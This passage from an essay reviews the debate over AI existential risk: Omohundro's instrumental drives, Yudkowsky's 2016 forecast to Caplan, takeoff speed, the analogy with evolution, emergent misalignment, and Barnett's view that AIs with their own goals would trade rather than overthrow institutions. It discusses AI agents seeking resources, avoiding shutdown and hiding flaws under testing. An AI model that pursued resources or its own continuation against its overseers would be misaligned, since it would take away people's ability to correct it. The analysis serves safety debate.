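The third premise, that most goals leave no room for people when a very powerful machine pursues them, has received the least direct testing because no machine in these experiments had that much power. The Riemann machine and the paperclip machine each maximize one thing. A language model that answers a question and stops does not behave like that, and Barnett is right that the old thought experiments describe such a model poorly.

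Such a model also doesn't meet the conditions under which Omohundro's drives would appear. It doesn't pursue a result over months, so it gains little from extra resources or from staying switched on. But developers increasingly use language models as agents for long tasks with many steps, and reward them for finishing. Those agents come closer to meeting the conditions. A chatbot's good behaviour is therefore weak evidence about how its successors will behave when an obstacle or a person gets in the way of a task.

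### Speed and a forecast from 2016

In 2016 Yudkowsky gave Caplan a version of the argument in three premises and a conclusion. Caplan accepted that AIs are "not automatically nice" and that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gain control of resources. He rejected the premise about rapid gains in ability because he thought Hanson had won his debate with Yudkowsky. He also thought the conclusion did not follow. He wrote that no species or government is automatically nice, so the argument needed the stronger premise that AIs have a real chance of being dangerously nasty. He found this premise plausible only because he thought governments would build nasty AIs on purpose. A reader objected that every large program ever written has had bugs, and that the world has no reset switch.

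Yudkowsky replied that he would be "pretty shocked" if ordinary life was still continuing two years after an AGI could pass for human under any test of ability that fits into an hour's conversation. He would be fairly shocked if anyone got that far before the end of the world, because he thought a machine would have to be well above human level to imitate a human so completely. He declined to name a year for AGI, but said that his plans assumed between 8 and 40 years.

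Barnett considers current language models to be general AIs, and on that view the two years have passed and humanity has survived. Yudkowsky's test requires much more than ordinary conversation, so he could say that the two years began later or have not begun. But the forecast fits badly with how AI developed. He had expected a machine to pass quickly through the range of human ability, but systems with a mixture of superhuman and subhuman skills have been in daily use for years. Researchers have had time to study weaker systems first, as Goertzel hoped. Caplan, by contrast, was too cautious about progress. He wrote that he would be grateful for self-driving cars within ten years, and driverless taxis were carrying passengers well before then.

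The harder question is whether AI now speeds up its own development, an effect Hanson and Yudkowsky could only express as an unknown function. If an AI company found that its models had produced no lasting increase in the pace of its research, that would count against a takeoff already under way inside the company. It would provide little evidence about the future, because a process that eventually leads to explosive growth can look slow for a long time. Hanson's position has held up better than Yudkowsky's so far, but the decisive evidence would come from the years in which AIs do most of the research.

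### Where people stand now

Yudkowsky has not become more hopeful. In 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is a fair summary of their position. They often compare AI training with natural selection. People who learn that sex evolved for reproduction still use contraception, and in their view training may likewise produce an AI that knows what its makers intended but wants something else.

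The online essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* objects that natural selection could never have aimed human motives directly at genetic fitness, because early humans had no concept of it. A language model learns what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean very early, so its training can make use of those concepts. The essay grants that a machine can understand a concept without being motivated by it, and claims only that early understanding makes these concepts *more likely* to shape the machine's motives.

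That claim is reasonable, and emergent misalignment partly supports it. If training on a few thousand bad answers can make a network act on its concept of a villain, training on good answers can presumably make it act on its concept of a decent person. But the same experiments show that training may also activate a concept the trainers did not intend. The analogy with evolution therefore overstates how hard it is to give an AI roughly the intended motives, but not how hard it is to know whether one has succeeded.

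Some people who work on AI safety now argue that AI will be aligned by default, meaning that ordinary training already produces models that try to do what their developers intend. They point out that as developers have applied more reinforcement learning, models have mainly become better at following instructions. They expect this good behaviour to carry over because each generation can help train and check the next. Their opponents answer that the behaviour of a model too weak to gain from disobedience is little evidence of how a stronger one will behave, and that a model can pass tests and still have problems, as the models trained on insecure code did. The optimists have more evidence than anyone had in 2000, but it comes mostly from systems that people could still correct.

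Barnett's optimism no longer depends on alignment. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he expects that even AIs with goals of their own would seek legal rights, take jobs and trade, because trade can benefit both sides and trying to overthrow human institutions would be a worse way to get what they want. He thinks such AIs might well leave people better off. Hanson made a similar case in 1998, and both arguments are weakest for the period after AIs stop depending on people.
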